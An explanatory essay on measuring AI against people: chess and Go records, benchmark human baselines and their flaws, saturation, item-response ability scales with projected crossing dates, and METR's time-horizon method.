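The engine's top-ranked move may not be the best practical choice for a person, either. *Complex Decisions and Performance Under Cognitively Bounded Rationality* finds that chess players who depart from the engine's choice do not necessarily do worse. Faster decisions depart from it more often but are associated with better performance on average. Perhaps experienced players use intuition to find moves that are easy for them to follow up, though they may also play faster when they already have a comfortable position. *Speed and Quality of Complex Strategic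 Decisions*, a 2026 paper that shares its authors with the 1890–2014 chess study, returns to this question. AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions* announced it with the phrase "The faster the better". Carlsen's unbeaten run came when his measured quality was below its peak, which also suggests that agreement with an engine misses part of what wins games between people.

### How much people gained on the machines

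A player who gives away 0.6 fewer points per move than a player of the old standard would gain about 18 points over the first 60 moves of a game of Go, since each player makes about 30 of them. By KataGo's estimate, that lead would raise the player's chance of winning from 50% to 68%. A player who scores 68% against an opponent is about 130 Elo points stronger.

This conversion is rough because KataGo's estimate assumes very strong play for the rest of the game, which people can't always manage, and because the calculation ignores any improvement after move 60. The two-point gain that Choi and colleagues found would give a higher figure, perhaps several hundred Elo points. But Bilalić and colleagues, citing the same work, put the best human Go player at almost 4,000 Elo and AlphaZero above 5,000. With a gap of 1,000 Elo points, the human can expect to win about three games in 1,000.

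In chess, the highest human rating rose from Garry Kasparov's 2720 in 1985 to Carlsen's 2872 in 2013, a gain of 5.4 points a year. Programs gained about 50 points a year. Human ratings are hard to compare across eras, but if we take them at face value, human improvement would have lengthened the time a program needed to close a 500-point gap from 10 years to only 11.2.

The Go record shows that human performance can level off before it reaches its limit. Thousands of professionals competed for 66 years with little measurable improvement, then got better within a couple of years once they could study a stronger player's moves. A forecast made in 2015 by extending the flat line would have been wrong about both people and machines.

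But that improvement could not have delayed the crossing, because it came from the machine that had already overtaken them. The evidence from West Germany suggests that such gains usually work this way, since chess computers helped only players weaker than the computers. The best players can learn little from a machine's moves until it is about as good as they are, and by then the curves are already meeting.

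## Benchmark scores measured against a human baseline

Few skills have historical records like those of chess and Go, so most recent comparisons between machines and people rely on benchmarks. Researchers usually test people once and then give the same questions to each new AI system.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known graph of such scores. It shows that machines once took decades to pass the human baseline on a benchmark but by 2021 often took only a few years. In 2023, Kiela and three co-authors added newer tests of language models in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post on the blog of the AI company Contextual AI. Our World in Data uses their figures in its chart of twelve benchmarks.

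### From raw scores to curves

The graph uses the same scale as Our World in Data's version, except that the starting system sits at −1 instead of −100. If *X* is a model's score, *H* the human baseline and *S* the starting score, it plots

(*X* − *H*) / |*S* − *H*|.

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Suppose the starting score was 60, people scored 90, and a later model scores 84. The model's value is (84 − 90) / |60 − 90|, or −0.2, so it has closed four-fifths of the original gap.

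The formula works only if higher scores are better. If the first system had an error rate of 20% and people had an error rate of 6%, the formula would give the first system +1 instead of −1, so whoever draws the graph must first convert error rates to accuracy.

The slope of each curve depends on which systems the benchmark's creators tested at the start. If they had also tested a stronger system that scored 80, the later model's value would be −0.6 instead of −0.2. Each further point gained would then raise the curve three times as much, but the curve would still cross the human baseline on the same date.

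Changing how models are tested can also alter the slope of the curves. Contextual AI notes that the newer curves are slightly less steep, partly because researchers had begun testing language models with few or no worked examples.

Scores have little room to rise above the human line. With a human baseline of 90 and a starting score of 60, a perfect score reaches only +0.33, and with a baseline of 97 it reaches only +0.08. Curves may bunch together just above zero because the models have almost no questions left to get right, so the bunching doesn't show that machines stop improving once they are slightly better than people.

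The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. The same results look quite different on this scale.

| | Raw score | Kiela graph | AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 60 | −1 | 67% |
| Later model | 84 | −0.2 | 93% |
| People | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| Perfect score | 100 | +0.33 | 111% |

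A percentage of the human baseline is easy to misread as the percentage of problems solved. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, rose from about 60% to close to 100% in a year, apparently as a share of the human baseline. But the same report reproduces a leaderboard on which the best model had solved only 76.8% of the problems by February 2026.

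Labels can also make a result seem broader than it is. Our World in Data labels the benchmark SQuAD 1.1 "Reading comprehension". In that test, the system marks the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. Kiela and colleagues don't consider this format representative even of answering questions about a given text, and mention that adding one relevant sentence to the passage could fool such systems. They stress that models with "super-human" scores had met only a narrow definition of human performance.

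### One test, several human lines

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in late 2023, 5 points above the non-experts and 26 below the experts.

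Most later comparisons use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Two expert baselines are in use. Stanford HAI uses 81.2%, the score of the expert validators who checked the questions. insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page that ranks AI models, gives 69.7% for PhD-level experts, so a model that scores 75% is above this baseline but below Stanford HAI's.

The way the questions were chosen may explain the difference. GPQA Diamond consists of questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This raises the validators' score, because their own correct answers helped decide which questions stayed in. The selection rule must have been somewhat looser than this, or the validators would have scored 100%. Experts who see the questions for the first time have no such advantage and should score lower. The figure of 69.7% fits this explanation, but it comes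 from a weak source, a page that miscalculates the gap between its two leading models.

The best GPQA score rose by an average of roughly 4 points a month between the benchmark's release and December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. At that pace, a model would need only about three months to get from the lower expert baseline, 69.7%, to the higher one, 81.2%. Using experts instead of skilled non-experts as the baseline moves the crossing by about a year.

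Comparisons can also inadvertently use different questions for people and machines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) compares the original GPQA study's expert baseline of 65% on the full set with o3's 87.7% on the Diamond subset, as reported by Stanford HAI. That gives o3 a lead of about 23 points, but its lead over the validators' score on the Diamond questions is 6.5 points.

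### One person or a whole panel

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. Margondai and colleagues report that 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded, but that people solved essentially every puzzle at least once. The human baseline is therefore 62% if measured by the share of attempts that succeeded, and close to 100% if measured by the share of puzzles that at least one person solved.

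If each person has a 62% chance of solving any puzzle, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people solves it is 1 − 0.38ⁿ, so the human baseline rises quickly with the size of the panel.

| People counted together | Share of puzzles that at least one solves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |

In practice the share would rise more slowly, because people tend to fail the same puzzles. The calculation also favours the panel by counting a puzzle as solved if any member solves it, while a real panel would have to recognise which member's answer was right.

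Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. By this calculation, that is well above the score for one person and just below the score for two. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages, but their evidence stops at the end of 2025. Seven of the 15 entries in Stanford HAI's February chart are already above 62%.

Whether a given model scores above the average human attempt can depend on how the testers ran it. GPT-5.2 scored below that average at two levels of reasoning effort (43.3% and 52.9%) and above it in a version labelled "Refine" (72.9%).

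The baseline for ImageNet, the image-labelling test, relies on even fewer people. According to AI Impacts, the trained human error rate of 5.1% comes from one annotator, the better of two, who labelled 1,500 test images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the annotator's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. The 2015 program's error rate of 4.5% is within that range. The program may well have overtaken the annotator that year, but the human score is too uncertain to prove it.

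The five untrained people had error rates of 11% to 26%. AlexNet, at 15.3%, did better than the median member of the group but worse than the best.

### What the people were allowed to do

The conditions of the human test can matter as much as who takes it. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 exceptionally hard medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not search the web or consult colleagues. The result is therefore a crossing only for unaided generalists, and it does not show how specialists would have done with their usual resources. The study also came from the AI system's vendor and had not been peer reviewed.

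Time limits have a similar effect. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, experts who had 15 minutes per question scored 53.7% and the best model scored 57.7%, according to Stanford HAI. With an hour per question, the experts might well have beaten the model.

People sometimes score badly on a benchmark because they disagree with its answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to judge items from nine benchmarks, most of which concern social or moral judgement. On average, they agreed with the official answers just under 70% of the time. When they had to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than if they had guessed. For example, the key marks the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but most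 people thought it was somewhat supportive.

A machine that matched this answer key perfectly would outscore people by 55 points while giving different answers from most of them. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tests, and had participants move a slider for each option instead of picking one answer, which may have lowered agreement. The problem is therefore probably much smaller in mathematics or chemistry.

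Factual tests have errors too. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, have faulty answers. Someone who knew every correct answer would lose marks on those questions, so a score in the low nineties may be about the highest that correct answers can earn.

### Better ways to obtain a human baseline

Developers often leave out the details that readers would need to judge a human baseline. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite work by Wei and colleagues on claims that a model scores "above human average" without any definition of the people's level of expertise. They propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but its questions about human baselines would suit almost any benchmark:

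- Who were the people, and how did the testers recruit them?
- What did they score, and how did their test differ from the one the AI system took?
- How did the testers elicit their performance?
- If there is no human baseline, why not, and what other comparison can the developer offer?

These rules would make a weak baseline easier to spot, but wouldn't make it stronger. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), suggests collecting scores from a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper-secondary education, roughly equivalent to American high school. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, examples, response format and access to outside tools.

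Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the single human baseline with a distribution of human scores. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would calculate the percentage of people whom an AI system outperforms in each. The resulting profile could show, for example, that a system is above the human median in reasoning but below it in learning.

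They describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at reasoning may not be the ones it beats at memory. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. Passing the median on all ten is therefore a stricter test than matching a typical person.

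The highest levels would remain hard to measure. In a sample of 1,000 people, the top 1% is only ten people, and Burnell and colleagues avoid using the sample's best score as a threshold because its uncertainty is difficult to quantify. A broad sample of adults also provides little information about specialists. Most people in it would presumably do badly on GPQA, so a machine could outscore nearly all of them and still score below a chemist on the chemistry questions.

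The plan would still improve on most existing baselines, because readers would know which people the machine had outscored and under what conditions. If researchers repeated it every few years with the same questions and compared the raw scores, they could also see whether people were improving.

### The standings in early 2026

Stanford HAI reports that AI systems have met or exceeded the human baseline on benchmarks including ImageNet, MMLU and the language test SuperGLUE. Results on newer tests are more mixed. Its figures are for early 2026, and later models may have improved on them.

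| Benchmark | Who the people were | Human score | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Expert validators of the questions | 81.2% | 93% |
| LongBench v2, long documents | Experts with a 15-minute limit | 53.7% | 57.7% |
| MMMU, college questions with images | The best human expert | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Video-MMMU, learning from videos | Human experts | 74.4% | 66% |
| ClockBench, reading analogue clocks | People reading the same clocks | 90.1% | 50.6% |

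MMMU and Video-MMMU are less comparable than their names suggest. On MMMU, the human baseline is the best expert's score, so models have almost certainly passed a typical expert. On Video-MMMU, the leaderboard that Stanford HAI used consists mostly of small or older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models may have stayed below the human baseline there only because nobody had entered a stronger one.

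The report gives no human baseline for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,700 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. The best AI score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. Most individuals would probably score far below 38.3%, since nobody is an expert in dozens of subjects, while a committee with a specialist for every question might score far above it. Nobody can date a crossing on this test without first choosing one of these baselines.

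### Tests that people choose because machines fail them

Benchmarks are not a random sample of what people can do. Contextual AI describes a cycle in which researchers look for what the best current models get wrong and build new tests from those mistakes. BIG-Bench Hard, one of the twelve benchmarks in Our World in Data's chart, consists of tasks on which models had done worse than people.

On Dynabench, the platform that gave the 2021 paper its name, annotators write questions and see at once how a current model answers. When they fool the model, other people check that the question has a sound answer. Selecting questions this way gives the model a poor starting score and people a good one. In one such collection, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, models that scored over 90% on older tests scored no more than 50% on the later rounds.

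This method can make models appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly but share only half of their errors. On a test made up only of the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. If the second model came out a year later, the graph would show a steep rise, although neither model is better. Kiela and colleagues try to limit the problem by having annotators write questions against several models at once.

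The human baseline can change too. Kiela and colleagues mention a project in which people did worse on questions that annotators had written to fool a stronger model. As models improve, annotators have to write harder questions to fool them, and these are often harder for people as well.

A benchmark eventually reaches *saturation*, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Researchers then move on to other tests. Suppose they always keep ten benchmarks in use. Each year machines pass the human baseline on five of them, and researchers replace those five with tests on which machines are still behind. Every January, machines are behind on all ten, yet after four years there have been 20 crossings. Looking only at the tests in current use would suggest no progress, and counting crossings would suggest constant success, but neither measures the share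 of human abilities that machines have matched.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They left human scores out of their definition because baselines are often missing or inconsistent, for which they also cite Wei and colleagues. Instead they compared the best and fifth-best model on each benchmark. If *R* is the gap between the two divided by its statistical uncertainty, their index of saturation is

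exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when the models' scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the scores diverge. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation.

The count of 29 saturated tests is uncertain because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the margin of error. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions, so they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model on that test scores 93% and the fifth-best 91%, the saturation index is 0.76, which they class as high. It would be almost zero if they counted all 10,000 questions. When they varied this setting, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. The index can also be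 high when all the leading models do equally badly, so some of the 29 tests may be far from solved.

Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, and those written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by crowd workers. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to tell whether secrecy helps.

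### The replacements fell too

Selection is only part of the explanation, because machines usually haven't struggled for long on each new set of tasks they had failed. The language benchmark GLUE was saturated within a year, though its creators considered it beyond the methods of the time. SuperGLUE, which was supposed to last longer, was saturated even sooner. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes this pattern of a benchmark and its successors saturating one after another, as well as cases where a sudden burst of progress followed a long period without any.

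*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that a model scored almost perfectly on MATH, a benchmark from 2021, in December 2024. It also describes rapid gains even on FrontierMath, whose problems can take experts hours or days. The best models scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 at its release in 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026.

Some of the rise in benchmark scores may come from developers training their models for particular tests. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models can guess which file contains a software fault from only a description of the fault, and that they guess correctly far more often in the projects SWE-bench uses than in others. This suggests that the models remember those projects. New questions in a familiar format reduce the problem but don't remove it, because developers can still train models on similar questions.

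Competitions for people provide a better check, since their organisers write new problems every year and don't choose them to be hard for machines. Grok-3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, as soon as the problems were available. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard with 28 of 42 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points, which was officially certified as gold-medal standard.

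Selection therefore explains why graphs of benchmarks contain so many crossings, and may partly explain why the curves are so steep. It doesn't explain why machines so quickly succeeded at tests that researchers had designed to be hard for them, or at contests designed for people. On questions with short answers that are easy to check, the progress is real and fairly broad.

A popular benchmark has to be cheap to run and easy to score, which excludes much of what people do. Stanford HAI notes that tests of physical tasks and of cooperation between several AI systems remain underdeveloped because they are hard to standardise. Robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a software simulation, but at only 12% of real household tasks.

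## People and models on one estimated ability scale

Researchers replace benchmarks so often that an old AI model and a new one may have no test in common. They can still compare the two on an *estimated ability scale*, a single scale of ability and test difficulty fitted statistically to scores on many benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks link the tests together. People have taken some of the same tests, so in principle the scale can also have a line for each group of people.

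### How overlapping tests make a scale

The method comes from educational testing, where *item response theory* lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simple version of it to AI. They give each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

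1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as ability rises above that level and 0% as it falls below, which gives an S-shaped curve. The Elo formula has the same shape, with an opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on the easier test, so its ability is 1. It scores 50% on the harder test, so that test has a difficulty of 1. Model B took only the harder test and scored 73%, so its ability is 2, one unit above model A's. We would expect model B to score 88% on the easier test.

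Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values that came closest to reproducing 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores they would have if every model had taken every test. They left out models with three scores or fewer. As with Elo ratings, only differences affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of a common-sense test called WinoGrande.

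GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in a nearly straight line, although the fit used no release dates. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed, the yearly gain usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. They also found signs that progress had sped up in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their method also detected a speedup in 38% of simulations that had none.

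### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives a range of plausible values for every other model. The index does not include a human score for comparison.

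A sudden rise on a benchmark with a steep slope may represent only modest progress. ARC-AGI (the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) have the same difficulty on the index, but a model needs to gain only about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

A single number also leaves out differences between models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

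### Groups of people entered as models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, published in early 2026, adds people to the scale of Ho and colleagues. The lab's researchers collected human scores from earlier studies, sorted them into groups, and entered each group in the data as if it were another model.

| Group | Who they are | Number of scores | Ability | Date models cross |
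|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 3 | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people from outside the field | 4 | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | People with or working towards a PhD in the field, and other professionals | 3 | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | Teams, or experts' combined judgements | 2 | 2.97 | No date given |
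| Top performer | Elite competitors | 2 | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The dates come from a straight line fitted to the abilities of the three best models at each point in time. The line rises by about 0.8 units a year. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues found, because the Policy Lab used different benchmarks and a different zero point. The strongest model in the Policy Lab's data was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the last date depends on extending the line well beyond any ability it had measured.

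If the projection is right, models will have gone from the level of the average human to that of the top performer in just under five years. Chess programs took about half a century to cover a similar range.

### Why the average human came out above the experts

The table leaves out eight of the original 38 benchmarks. When the Policy Lab included all 38, the average human had a higher estimated ability than both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

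In an invented example, models do badly on a common-sense test, so the fit gives it a difficulty of 3. They do better on a physics test, which gets a difficulty of 2. Both tests have a slope of 1. Average people take only the common-sense test and score 90%, which puts their ability at 5.2. Physicists take only the physics test and score 80%, which puts theirs at 3.4. The average person appears much more able than the physicist because difficulty on this scale mostly reflects how models perform.

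More data would reveal the problem but not solve it. If average people also took the physics test and scored 25%, that result alone would put their ability at 0.9, and no single number can fit both 0.9 and 5.2.

The formula assumes that a test is equally difficult for everyone who takes it. This is part of what psychologists call *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test measures the same ability in the same way in every group. The assumption is reasonable for people, because someone who can solve doctoral chemistry problems can nearly always answer common-sense questions too, but models often solve the chemistry problems and get the common-sense questions wrong.

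The eight benchmarks that the Policy Lab removed include ARC-AGI, WinoGrande and SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which nine ordinary people averaged 84%. Most of the average human's high scores came from tests of this kind. Without them, the average human's position depends largely on MMLU, the general knowledge test, on which crowd workers scored 34.5%. The average human then falls to the bottom, and the ranking is in the expected order again.

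### A correction for people, a choice for machines

There is a good case for removing the eight tests. The analysis had rated the average human as more able than the experts, which was clearly wrong, so it needed some correction. A scale that gives each test-taker one number can't fit tests when the ones harder for people are easier for models, and examiners commonly discard questions that are oddly hard for one group.

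But the Policy Lab removed these tests *because* people find them easy and models find them hard. Leaving them out presumably lowers the human lines relative to the models and makes the crossing dates earlier. The restored order among the groups of people doesn't justify the dates, because the groups could be in the right order and still be at the wrong height on the scale.

In another experiment, the Policy Lab kept all the benchmarks but gave generalists and experts an assumed score of 100% wherever average people had scored over 90%. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, which suggests that gaps in the data caused much of the anomaly. This fix raises the experts' estimated ability, whereas removing the tests mainly lowers the average human's. Both produce a more sensible order among people, but they would give different crossing dates.

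The removal seems to be a correction when ranking people, but a choice about which question to ask when comparing them with machines. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab says the dates apply to technical and scientific questions with definite answers. When it published the work on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that models can't have passed average people and experts, because both are still employable. The Lab's researchers replied that real experts had taken these tests and done worse than the leading models, which does not mean that models can do the experts' jobs.

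Models have since improved at the kind of test that was removed. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to one of the removed benchmarks, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese news report, gives Astra's score as 62.7% with the standard software for running models and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Including such tests in a new fit might therefore delay the crossings less than it would have in 2025.

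### Human lines drawn from 14 scores

The five human lines depend on 14 scores. Four of the five groups have only two or three scores each, and Ho and colleagues would have excluded a model with so few. One of the experts' three scores, 89.8% on MMLU, is an estimate by the people who made the benchmark. TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, is one of the average human's three scores but is also on the list of removed tests, so that group may have only two.

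The date for top performers matters most, but some of the weakest evidence is for this group. It has two scores. The best player on GeoBench, which involves identifying the country where a photograph was taken, scored 90%. A three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist also scored 90% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. That score covered all levels of MATH, but the Policy Lab entered it under Level 5, the hardest, where the medallist would probably have scored lower.

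A model had an almost perfect score on MATH by December 2024, so the medallist's result on that test can hardly explain why top performers are placed almost two units above a model from 2025. Their high placement probably comes mostly from GeoBench, which is based on a geography game. Ho and colleagues identified GeoBench as a test that a single ability score predicts poorly, because Google's models do better on it than expected and several of Anthropic's do worse. The projection of October 2027 may therefore depend largely on one person's GeoBench result.

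Near the top of the S-curve, small errors in a score also produce large errors in estimated ability. With a slope of 1, a score of 90% puts the test-taker 2.2 units above the difficulty of the test. A score of 85% would put them 1.7 units above it, and 95% would put them 2.9 units above it. If both of the top performers' scores were five points higher, the crossing would come about 11 months later. If they were five points lower, it would come about 7 months earlier.

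The choice of curve has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the models' scores about as well. If this line is as steep as the S-curve at the 50% mark, a score of 90% means an ability only 1.6 units above the test's difficulty, and the crossing would come almost nine months earlier. The Policy Lab's 95% interval for the date, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out uncertainty about the human level, so it is much too narrow.

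The human lines are flat because each group is assigned one ability for all years. Nobody has tested any group at two dates in a way that would reveal a change. The domain experts' two scores on GPQA Diamond come from people recruited in different ways, so they don't show whether experts are getting better or worse.

This projection assumes that top performers don't improve, which is probably a smaller problem than the level of ability it assigns them. If top performers improved at a tenth of the models' pace from May 2025 onwards, the crossing would come only about three months later.

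### Forty mathematicians and FrontierMath

The estimated ability of the committee of experts is based partly on *FrontierMath*, a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 is a separate set of even harder problems.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition the organisation held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. About 40 people took part in eight teams, and most teams were split roughly evenly between subject experts and exceptional undergraduates. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. They could search the web and write code, but could not use generative AI.

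The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems. Eight problems (35%) were solved by at least one team, and the Policy Lab uses this figure for a committee of experts. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 5 problems (22%), less than one more than the average team. It solved none of the problems that all eight teams failed to solve.

Epoch AI regards the 35% human score as too generous in one way, because it counts eight human attempts at each problem against one by the model. It regards the 19% human score as too harsh, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects. The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for that raises the 19% to about 30% and the 35% to about 52%. The same adjustment would give o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, but the model scored 19% there, so Epoch AI doesn't put much trust in the adjustment. It settled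 on a human baseline between 30% and 50%, and expected AI to exceed that by the end of 2025.

If FrontierMath were the committee's only test and had a slope of 1, moving its score across this range, from 19% to 52%, would raise its estimated ability by 1.5 units. At the Policy Lab's rate of progress, models would need almost two years to gain that much. Ho and colleagues say that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. That would make the committee look too strong.

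### Results since the projection

The Policy Lab named FrontierMath one of the two hardest benchmarks in its data and considered elite individual performance out of reach for now. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to ASCII. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before.

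The human score of 35 and Astra's 97.6 come from different problems, so the difference between them does not measure Astra's lead over people. Epoch AI gave the teams 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, chosen partly to suit their expertise. Astra's score is for Tier 4, which the teams did not attempt.

The two scores also come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of problems, leaving 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. In the lower tiers, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5. If the 23 competition problems were typical, about ten had errors, and the teams may have lost marks for correct answers.

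Even so, Astra would almost certainly beat those teams under the competition's rules, since it did far better on harder problems. But the rules gave people very little time. Five people working for four and a half hours have about one person-hour for each of 23 problems. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and that the hardest take days. With a specialist for every problem and no time limit, people might also score close to 100%, in which case no AI system could show a clear lead on this test.

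Progress looks less dramatic on the combined scale. GPT-5 is 20 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Astra is another 16 above GPT-5. The first gap is about 0.7 to 0.8 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues, depending on the version of Sonnet, so the second should be about 0.6. Models seem to be slightly further apart on the Policy Lab's version of the scale, which would put Astra at roughly 3.4 to 3.7, above the committee of experts (2.97) but well below the top performer (4.53). The Policy Lab's trend line reaches about 3.6 in September 2026, so models seem to be close to that trend.

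This conversion is rough because the two scales use different benchmarks. But it shows how a model can solve nearly every problem in one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks and still be a year away from the "top performer" line. October 2027 now looks too late for a crossing on mathematics problems with a known answer and a time limit, though it could be too early for other skills.

Epoch AI has already moved on to problems that no human has solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. The human score starts at zero because the problems are unsolved, so a machine that solved one would be ahead of everyone who had tried that problem. However, the benchmark can't show how long people would have needed to solve it.

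## Task length measured in human working time

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own, measures machine capability in human working time, whereas the comparisons so far have scored people and machines on the same test. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A graph of time horizons has no human line because human working time is the unit on the vertical axis. If people get faster at a task, its length on this measure falls.

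### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from picking out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person seconds, to making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes hours.

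People are timed as they attempt the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit an S-curve to this decline. The formula resembles the one behind the estimated ability scales, but human time takes the place of a fitted difficulty. If *h* is the system's horizon, *t* the length of a task and *β* the steepness of the curve, the predicted success rate is

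1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%.

Suppose a system completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so the horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, lies midway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. That is one hour, two doublings above 15 minutes and two below four hours. The curve's steepness is 0.6, roughly the average for the original set of tasks according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). On the same curve, the system completes 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

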